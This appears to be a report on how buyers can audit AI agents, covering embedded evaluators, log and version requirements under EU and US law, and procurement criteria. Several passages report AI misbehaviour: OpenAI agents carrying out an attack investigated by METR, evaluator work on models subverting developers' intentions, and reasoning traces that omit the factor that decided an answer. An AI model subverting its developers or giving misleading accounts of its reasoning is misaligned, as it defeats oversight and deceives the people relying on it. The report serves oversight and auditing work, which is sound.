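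Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test claims about, for example, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to monitoring records and to versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

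Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. OpenAI promised the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz is right that this is less access than employees have. It may still be enough to test a well-defined claim, but evaluators who see only what a particular question requires are less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about.

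Most of this work is about the danger that people lose control of AI, so none of these teams is likely to examine a mistaken refund. Some of their results could still help the retailer. Apollo will test whether OpenAI could detect subversion by reading a model's reasoning, which could help show how far to trust a raw trace. Davies and Bearman recommend that embedded evaluators repeat their audit of what developers disclose about monitorability. They point out that outsiders cannot reproduce most of the developers' scores without the raw traces.

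### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes?

An auditor that depends on its client's money has a reason to be lenient. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. It couldn't have analysed that much material in the time available without them, so even an unpaid evaluator may rely on the company's free resources.

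Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they run a business group together under a deal they announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success that METR doesn't, though it may well do honest work.

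The alternatives need funding. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote Ojewale's paper on audit trails, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

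The company usually also has a say in the scope. OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face investigation and added one of the seven questions. Under its new agreement with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within the training run the two selected. Auditors should therefore state in their reports which questions were off limits, as METR did.

The most open disagreement is over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though both had promised the opposite in September. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve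 reports by new evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI may be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

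Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make an embedded evaluator's job harder.

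### Should published evidence come first?

Cotra thinks talk of verification and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can.

She expects published evidence to help companies learn from one another, since competitors find it hard to share details privately. She also expects it to bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development. Her third reason, the most important for a buyer, is that readers can judge an evaluator that publishes its evidence and methods. If it publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

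Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them, with public reports. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a precise claim helps an investigator decide what evidence to collect. Cotra's objection is also weaker for ordinary products than for the loss of human control, since auditors don't need a new science to check whether an agent queried a database before each payment.

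Auditors need confidential access to some evidence because publishing it would expose customers' data or help attackers. But they can nearly always publish their questions, a list of the records they received, their methods and the gaps that remain.

### Is the audited model the one that customers use?

Even an excellent audit describes a system at one moment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certification should name the model version, safety settings and deployment it covers, and should lapse when something important changes. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change has to be for a certification to lapse. The retailer also has to know whether the refund agent ran the version the auditor examined.

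One approach is a signed build. The developer calculates a hash of the model's weights, system prompt and harness, and the auditor digitally signs the hash to show which version it tested. The developer can then set its servers to load only a build with that hash. But customers can't see the servers, so they have to trust the developer to run that check.

Hardware attestation can let an outsider check that the software a developer is running is the version that was audited. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer calculates a hash of the software as the software loads. When the outsider sends the chip a random number, the chip signs that number together with the hash. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the hash of the audited version. The random number prevents the developer from resending an old reply.

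The guarantee covers only what the chip measured. If the developer adds a new system prompt on another machine, the hash of the weights will still match. The developer could also run the audited model on one server for inspections and send customers to a different one, unless the customer's connection is tied to the chip that produced the answer. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer and assume nobody has tampered with the hardware.

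Brundage and colleagues make hardware attestation part of level 4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a related system that uses secure areas of Nvidia chips for confidential evaluations, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

A statistical comparison of answers, like the test Gao and colleagues ran on hosted Llama models, is more practical, and Brundage and colleagues include one at level 2. An auditor inside the company would have the reference copy that the retailer lacks. But the comparison may still miss a company that substitutes another model for only a few requests, a weakness that Cai and colleagues found.

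An auditor can also replay a recorded case, such as the 3 March refund, if the vendor has kept the exact model, prompt, settings and conversation, along with everything the tools returned. The auditor feeds the saved tool results to the agent, so no money moves, and checks whether it again picks the wrong customer.

The same inputs may not produce the same answer, because models often choose their words partly at random. If the fault occurs in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of missing it in 100 replays is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The auditor would need about 300 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Reproducing the fault would show that this version can make the mistake, but it wouldn't prove that the same thing caused it on 3 March.

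Replay also requires the vendor to keep old models available. METR couldn't try to reproduce the Hugging Face agents' behaviour with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model. If OpenAI still has the encrypted copy, a later investigation could presumably run it under tighter controls, but only with OpenAI's permission.

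## What must vendors record and disclose by law?

METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed. If the refund agent's vendor refuses to hand over its records, the retailer would need a law that compels disclosure, and hardly any laws do that for ordinary commercial agents. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logs only for uses it classes as high-risk, which don't include shop refunds. The new American state laws mostly concern catastrophes and the few companies that build the largest models.

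### Logs and instructions for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. The refund agent's vendor is therefore a provider and the retailer is a deployer. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk. A bank that bought a system to score loan applicants would therefore get protections that the retailer doesn't.

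The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The provider mostly decides which fields to log for these purposes. The Article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

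The bank's vendor has no such list. It would have trouble arguing that a log without version numbers could reveal a substantial modification, but Article 12 doesn't mention tool-call arguments or protection against later edits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log with tool calls and model versions doesn't satisfy the Article, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and AI over who was supposed to check what. That is a demanding reading of a short text, but a bank could hardly monitor its loan system properly without knowing which decisions its staff had reviewed.

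Article 19, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, places the same duty on deployers. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, and neither article gives the deployer a right to copy the provider's logs. If the bank's log is on the vendor's server, the vendor must keep it, but the bank needs a contract to be sure of seeing it. Six months is also short. A vendor that kept logs only that long could delete an entry for 3 March in early September.

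The deployer has a right to instructions for use. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires them to cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and any changes the provider had planned at the time of the first conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before sale. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The provider must keep its fuller records, the technical documentation, available to national authorities for ten years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* explains. That documentation has to describe relevant changes to the system over its lifetime, so it would contain much of a version history, but the bank has no right to read it. Under Article 86, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes, people can obtain explanations of individual decisions based on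 Annex III systems. They ask the deployer, not the vendor, so the bank may still have to explain its decisions.

None of the duties in Articles 12, 13, 18, 19 and 26 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards. It also exempts systems already on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a loan-scoring system in November 2027 might therefore go years without a legal right to proper logs. A new model might count as a significant change, but a vendor could argue that it had planned such updates from the start.

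### Does hidden reasoning breach Article 13?

Article 13 seems to provide the best legal argument against hiding a model's reasoning. It requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". One might argue that a bank can't interpret a rejection if it can't read why the system rejected the applicant.

The argument fails for the refund agent, because the agent isn't high-risk. It will be worth considering for the bank after December 2027, but it is still weak as a general claim. The Article doesn't mention reasoning text, and it requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A vendor might satisfy it with a list of the factors that most affected each score, error rates for different groups of applicants, and clear advice on when a person should take over. The raw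 chain of thought might not be enough, because it often omits the factor that decided the answer.

The duty also falls on the provider of the loan-scoring system, which may have bought its model from OpenAI or Anthropic and never seen the raw text either. The model developer wouldn't breach Article 13 just by withholding that text. But if the provider couldn't make its system's output interpretable without the raw text, it would have to use a different model or stay out of the loan-scoring market.

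A displayed trace could cause a vendor more legal trouble than a hidden one. The instructions for use must be "complete, correct and clear". If they say the reasoning panel shows the reason for each decision, but the vendor knows it shows a summary that may omit the reason, the instructions are arguably incorrect.

Buyers should also be careful with the word "transparency" in a vendor's compliance statement, because it may refer only to the Act's Article 50, which has the word in its title and generally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI and put machine-readable marks on generated content. A refund agent could comply fully with Article 50 without keeping an action log.

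### What a model developer owes the companies that build on it

The model inside the refund agent comes under separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The 2026 amendments did not defer these duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Article 53 requires the developer to document the model for the authorities and to give a smaller set of information to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. The refund agent's vendor is a downstream provider if it bought the model from someone else. The retailer is not, so Article 53 doesn't require the developer to give it any documents directly.

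The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that model developers must give downstream providers. The list includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters (roughly, its weights) and licence, as well as the type and origin of its training data and how the developer selected it. It doesn't include the goals of post-training or how the model's behaviour differs from the previous version's.

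The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns these duties into a form, which marks each item with the people it is meant for. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can request most of it. Several of the items that would help the retailer go no further than that:

| Item on the form | Downstream providers | Regulators, on request |
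|---|---|---|
| Model name and list of public versions | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range | The figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Type and general origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Training stages, methods and what the developer optimised the model for | No | Yes |
| Reasons for the main design choices in training | No | Yes |

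Even the regulator may not learn much about training from the form. The recommended length is 400 words for describing the training process and 200 for the reasons behind it, which leaves little room to describe a change in how readily the model approves refunds. The form also has no separate item for whether a reward function had access to the chain of thought, which was the error Anthropic reported. The AI Office can request more information, but only if it needs it for its work.

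Two other commitments in the Code may be more useful. Developers must update the documentation when they release a new version of a model and keep the old editions until ten years after the model went on the market, so a regulator could compare editions. Downstream providers can also ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days, subject to its trade secrets. The refund agent's vendor could use this to ask whether the latest snapshot had become more lenient with claims, but the retailer would have to persuade the vendor to do so.

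The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a developer has complied with the Act. Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey Article 53. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any customer. Under the 2026 Regulation, it can order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can inspect their premises. It can also order them to retain data, which matters when a log is about to expire. Its remit over finished products mainly covers those whose vendor also made the underlying model, so it would more likely include ChatGPT Agent than a refund agent built on another company's model. A company that gives the AI Office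 misleading information risks a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Other laws apply when a vendor misleads a buyer.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties are to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

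Covered developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Buyers therefore get a public, dated notice of major versions, but no information about system prompts, the harness or smaller updates, and no log of what an agent did. The risk assessments concern incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so they don't cover a mistaken payment of 4,200 euros.

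SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements only when they concern catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains.

California's AB 2013 comes closer to a record of training changes. Its requirement, mentioned in the preamble to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has applied to generative AI systems since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a summary of the data they trained on, including its sources, whether they bought or licensed any of it and whether it contains personal information. They must do this again after a substantial modification, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance.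 But the law covers only data, so the summary could stay the same if a developer changed the rewards and kept the data. The law also accepts a high-level summary, which may be no more specific than the short passages in system cards.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both closely follow California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York also requires large developers to identify themselves to the state, in disclosures similar to a registration. Illinois requires independent audits for developers that earned more than 500 million dollars in the preceding year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that New York and California do not require such audits.

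The annual Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules in the bill on the auditor's access to records and on the publication of results. The audits improve on self-reporting, but they check whether the developer has complied with the Act, which is about catastrophic risk. The retailer would learn little from a clean result about whether its refund agent looks up orders before paying.

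The retailer couldn't sue under the Illinois law either. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft.

### What the US government asks for as a buyer

Federal agencies get more documentation than private buyers because their contracts require it. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies what to require when they buy large language models. The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so its purpose is narrower than an audit's. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guidance and a way to report problems. An agency that needs more can ask about training, system prompts, test results and changes other companies made to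 the model.

Vendors don't have to give a retailer the same material, but a vendor that already sells to the government has presumably written it. That vendor will find it harder to claim that the documents don't exist or would cost too much to prepare. The memorandum doesn't require a detailed action log as standard, and it discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

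### When a transparency claim is deceptive

Much of the AI industry's openness is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, but no statute required this and either company could withdraw. Breaking a public promise that customers relied on can still have legal consequences, because general laws against deception apply to AI as they do to other products.

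In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decision. The company needn't have intended to mislead, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. In the EU, a 2006 directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, and a separate directive protects consumers.

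If the refund vendor advertises "a summary of the agent's reasoning" and the panel shows one, the claim is true. "See exactly why the agent made every decision" is much riskier, because the vendor would need evidence that its summaries match the raw text and that the raw text reflects how the agent actually made its decisions. A slogan such as "AI you can see through" is probably too vague for a regulator to pursue.

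No published enforcement case appears to concern a claim that a reasoning trace shows how an AI system reached its decisions. The nearest cases concern other factual claims. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its facial-recognition software as trained on millions of faces, when the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. In 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate, although it scored 53 per cent in a test on general writing. Both companies settled.

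Those claims contained numbers that the FTC could compare with training records or test results. A regulator investigating a reasoning panel would need the raw text and the action log for a similar comparison, and it can demand both. The retailer can usually demand them only by going to court, unless its contract gives it that right.

### Which records the law reaches

The last row of the table lists what the retailer would have to secure by contract.

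| Rule and starting date | Version history | Action log | Training changes | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Planned changes for the deployer; fuller history for authorities | Yes, for at least six months, by whoever controls it | In technical documentation, for authorities | Not required; the output must be interpretable |
| EU general-purpose model rules: 2 August 2025 | Model versions and release dates, for downstream providers | No | General description, for regulators on request | No |
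| California SB 53: 1 January 2026 | Public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | No | No | No |
| California AB 2013: 1 January 2026 | No | No | Public summary of training data only | No |
| New York RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315: 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar to SB 53 | No | No | No |
| US federal procurement memorandum: December 2025 | Model, system or data card, for agencies | No | Some detail, if an agency asks | No |
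| Left to the retailer's contract | The exact snapshot, prompt, harness and settings on 3 March | The complete entries, a longer retention period and a right to export them | What changed between the old and new snapshots, and how behaviour differed | The raw text for a disputed payment, or an independent person's access to it |

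## How can a buyer test a transparency claim?

The law doesn't require most of the records in the refund case, so the retailer's contract has to. But a contract can promise an action log that the vendor's software doesn't write. The retailer should therefore ask for a trial account and test the records before it signs.

Public buyers have already published much of what to ask for. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are template terms that a public body can attach to a contract, though the Commission calls them a working document without official status. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local agencies, has a questionnaire for vendors called the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for US federal agencies, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of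 Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. After two rounds of comments, it issued a different final version, which took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

### Ten criteria

In the last column, "synthesis" means that all or part of the criterion is drawn from cases such as the Claude Code changes and the gap in Copilot's log, rather than from a published source. The tests are also synthesis.

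| Criterion | Question to ask | Test to run | What failure looks like | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version on every response | Which snapshot, system prompt and harness produced this answer? | Run a task that needs several model calls and look for identifiers on each | A product name, an alias, or calls with no identifier | Ojewale and colleagues; identifiers on every response are synthesis |
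| 2. Notice of changes | How early will you tell us, and will you send results from before and after? | Compare past notices with the version history | Changes without notices, or notices without results | GSA's draft; before-and-after results are synthesis |
| 3. Pinned version | Can we stay on this version, and rerun it after you replace it? | Rerun a saved case on an older version and check which version answers | The old version has gone, or another one answers | GovAI Coalition; later reruns are synthesis |
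| 4. Log of every action | Does software record each tool call, with its arguments, result and approval? | Set tasks that include a failed lookup and a refused payment, then compare the log with the buyer's own systems | The buyer's systems show an action that the log lacks | European Commission, on automatic logs; the fields are partly synthesis |
| 5. Export | Can we copy the log to storage that you can't alter? | Export a day's entries and open them without the vendor's software | A dashboard, a PDF, or entries without arguments | GSA's draft, on open formats; the buyer's own storage is synthesis |
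| 6. Retention | How long do you keep entries, and who gets them when the contract ends? | Request an entry from near the end of the promised period | The entry has gone, or nobody can say when it expires | European Commission |
| 7. Labelled reasoning | Is this text raw or a summary, and which model wrote it? | Ask the vendor to trace one displayed sentence back to its source | The vendor can't, or it presents a summary as the model's own words | Li and colleagues |
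| 8. Faithfulness results | How often does the text mention a factor that changed the answer? | Plant a hint in test cases and count the mentions | A score that comes without the hints, judge or model version | Synthesis |
| 9. Training changes | What changed in training between the last two snapshots, and how did behaviour change? | Get the answer in writing, then run both snapshots on the same cases | A model card that describes only the new snapshot | European Commission, in part |
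| 10. Audit rights | May someone we choose inspect the records, how often and at whose cost? | Ask for a full reconstruction of one trial transaction | A SOC 2 report in place of access | European Commission |

Vendors can answer yes to most of these questions, so the retailer should always ask for an example. The FactSheet, for instance, has a row for how often models change, whether the user can stay on the current one, and what documentation comes with new versions. A vendor could fill in that row with a link to its website, but bluffing is harder when the retailer asks for the last three notices the vendor sent to customers.

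The retailer's own results are better evidence than the vendor's because they come from its refund cases. To get them, it needs access to both the old and new versions at the same time. GSA's draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide both for at least 30 days before replacing a major version, and 15 days for a minor one. In 30 days, the retailer could run its weekly set of 400 cases four times on each version. The draft also required contractors to disclose when a system routed a request to a particular model, and why. A similar term would have covered the Codex user whose requests went to an older model without notice.

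The log test should include some unusual requests. Copilot's log had a gap only when the user asked for a summary without a link, so a demonstration of normal use would not have revealed it. The retailer could cancel a task halfway through, ask for the same refund twice, or tell its agent to leave the order number out of its reply. If the retailer's order database shows 37 queries from the agent that day, the log should also show 37.

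For the seventh criterion, Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning trace, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user interface. A summary may leave out hesitation and backtracking that would have shown a reader how sure the model was, but a vendor can pass this criterion with a summary if it labels the summary accurately.

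The eighth criterion takes more work to test, but the retailer can run a small hint experiment itself. Suppose it takes 300 claims that the agent refuses and adds to each the note "A store manager has already promised this refund", which company policy tells the agent to ignore. The agent now approves 60 of them, and 21 of those 60 traces (35 per cent) mention the note. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 47 per cent. The retailer should also rerun the original claims without the note, since some answers change by chance. A rate of 35 per cent is a good reason to reject the claim that the trace shows why the agent decided, but not to reject a vendor that offers the trace as a rough guide.

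### The reconstruction drill

Ojewale and colleagues describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The drill below, which is also this report's own synthesis, tests whether a vendor's records are good enough for an outsider to do this.

1. The retailer chooses a past transaction without telling the vendor which one. During a trial, it can use one from the first week.
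2. A member of staff writes down what the retailer's own order and payment systems show, and keeps it sealed.
3. An outsider, such as an accountant who has never used the agent, receives only the files that the vendor's export produced. The outsider can't open the dashboard or call the vendor.
4. Within a day, the outsider states which version ran, what it did and in what order, which data it used, and who or what approved the result. Each answer must point to a record.
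5. The retailer compares the answers with the sealed notes and marks each one as established, unsupported or wrong.

An unsupported answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. Anyone could guess that a refund agent looked up the order.

Suppose the agent that paid 4,200 euros to the wrong customer on 3 March could have come from either of two vendors. Vendor A exports a well-written page of reasoning: "I located order 8841, confirmed the customer's details and issued a refund within policy." The page also gives the model snapshot, prompt number and harness version, but Vendor A keeps no action log. Vendor B exports the log entries for the lookup and the payment, but no reasoning.

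| Question | Vendor A: trace, no log | Vendor B: log, no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Established | Established |
| What did it do? | Unsupported: the page mentions a check and a refund, but no payee | Established: it looked up order 8841, received customer 2075 and paid customer 3160 |
| Which data did it use? | Unsupported: the page gives an order number, but not the record that came back | Established: order 8841 and the bank details of customer 3160 |
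| Who or what approved it? | Unsupported: "within policy" could refer to a person or a rule | Established: an automatic rule for payments below 5,000 euros |

Vendor A provides one of the four answers, and Vendor B provides all four. Vendor B still can't tell the retailer why the agent switched customers, but the retailer doesn't need to know that to prevent a repeat. It can have a programmer block any payment whose payee differs from the customer on the order. With only Vendor A's page, the retailer wouldn't know whether to repair the database, the agent or the approval rule.

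A better trace would be of limited help to Vendor A. Even if the raw text stated that the agent had settled for a customer with a similar name, the outsider couldn't establish what the agent had looked up or whom it had paid. Buyers should therefore secure the log before negotiating for the trace.

One successful drill proves little. If a share f of transactions have broken records, the chance of finding at least one in n random drills is:

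1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records are broken, 20 drills have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the retailer would need 59 drills for a 95 per cent chance. Few companies have time for that many. A company can instead have software compare every refund in the payment system with the vendor's log each night, and save the drills for a few difficult cases, such as a refund that a manager approved or a task that was running when the version changed.

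### Why an average score misleads

A purchasing team might rate each vendor from 0 to 10 on every criterion and add up the results. The ratings below are invented, but they fit the two vendors in the drill. The retailer might set these minimums for an agent that pays refunds.

| Criterion | Vendor A | Vendor B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version on every response | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2. Notice of changes | 9 | 7 | 6 |
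| 3. Pinned version | 9 | 8 | None |
| 4. Log of every action | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 5. Export | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 6. Retention | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 7. Labelled reasoning | 10 | 0 | None |
| 8. Faithfulness results | 9 | 0 | None |
| 9. Training changes | 8 | 6 | None |
| 10. Audit rights | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 8.2 | 6.5 | |

If the retailer chose by average score, it would pick Vendor A, which can't show whom its agent paid. Vendor B's low score is partly unfair, because it gets zeros on two criteria about describing a trace, which it doesn't offer. Excluding those criteria for Vendor B raises its average to 8.1, which is still below Vendor A's.

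Averaging the scores fails because the criteria depend on one another. Vendor A earns 9 for export and 10 for retention because it exports its reasoning pages promptly and stores them for years, but those marks mean little because the pages don't contain the agent's actions. Giving the action log more weight helps, but if it counts for 30 per cent of the total, a vendor with no log can still score 7 out of 10.

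Minimum requirements avoid this. Vendor A fails on the log, whatever its other marks, and Vendor B passes all six. The retailer can then use average marks to choose between vendors that pass. Averages also suit the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much companies disclose overall and isn't designed to determine whether a customer could investigate a payment.

If the minimum rating is 6, a vendor rated 5 fails, even though another rater might have given it a 6. Buyers can reduce this problem by replacing ratings with facts that two people would agree on, such as whether each payment in the log names a payee. Every vendor might also fail. The retailer could then let the agent propose refunds and have a clerk pay them through the retailer's own system, which keeps its own record of who received the money.

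### Contract terms a buyer can borrow

Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests that buyers of off-the-shelf products start with a gap analysis, comparing the vendor's standard terms with their own requirements. They can then take wording for the gaps from public templates. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says the EU clauses are already becoming a reference for contracts between private companies.

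Under the European Commission's clauses, the supplier must keep the automatic logs under its control for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. For a contract of several years, that is much longer than the six months the AI Act requires. Real-time access to the logs is optional, and the retailer should choose it. The clauses don't list the fields a log must contain, so the retailer should also attach its own list. The standard terms in the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) give the state reasonable access to security logs at no cost. The free access is worth copying, but a security log may show who signed in without showing whom an agent paid.

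The contract should also specify who owns the log. GSA's March draft counted logs that contained government information as government data. The final clause excludes metadata and logs from the outputs that the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If a retailer copied the final wording, its right to export "its data" might not cover the log.

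The final clause is better on reasoning. When a system uses reasoning, retrieval or agent steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps it records, through the user interface if there is one, through an API and in an audit trail. MeriTalk reports that the clause expressly distinguishes this summary from an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. Private contracts could usefully make the same distinction, so that a vendor can't offer one as a substitute for the other. But a summary might include "issued refund" without the customer's name, so the retailer should ask for the full arguments and results.

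Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists two deadlines for reporting changes. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the language model. If the model's developer retires it, they must report this within five business days. These examples don't include a rewritten system prompt or a lower reasoning effort, the kinds of change that caused problems in Claude Code. The retailer should therefore define "material change" to include the model, prompt, harness and default settings, with an exception for urgent security fixes that the vendor reports afterwards. The European clauses would leave a similar gap. They require updated documentation at least after every "substantial modification", which covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance with the clauses or alter the system's intended purpose.

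The European clauses are strongest on audits. The buyer can order one every calendar year and after any substantial modification, use an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff and publish the conclusions. It pays the auditor, and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A supplier that misses the deadline for repairs is automatically in default. GSA's final clause also lets the government run automated tests on the system and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

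The National Law Review recommends that a contract require the vendor to maintain logs and give notice of model updates, and both terms are useful. It also recommends requiring the vendor to at least describe how its system arrives at outputs. This would get the retailer very little, because a vendor could comply with a paragraph of marketing or a reasoning summary, so it shouldn't replace any of the other terms.

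Vendors have a serious objection to many of these terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from a trade association of government suppliers, argues that most contractors only build on a model or use one, so they can't force its developer to change its standard terms, keep particular logs or disclose intermediate steps. The association wanted contractors to owe "commercially reasonable efforts" wherever they depend on the developer, and to bear no liability if the developer refuses.

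The objection is right about raw reasoning and training records, which the refund agent's vendor may never see. It is much weaker for the harness, the system prompt and the record of tool calls, because the vendor usually runs those itself. The retailer's contract can therefore require the vendor to log every action and report every change to its own software, without exception. For the model, the contract can require the vendor to ask the developer for information, pass on whatever it receives, and tell the retailer if the developer refuses. Legal 500 notes that under GSA's stricter approach, contractors may be responsible even when they don't control the underlying model.

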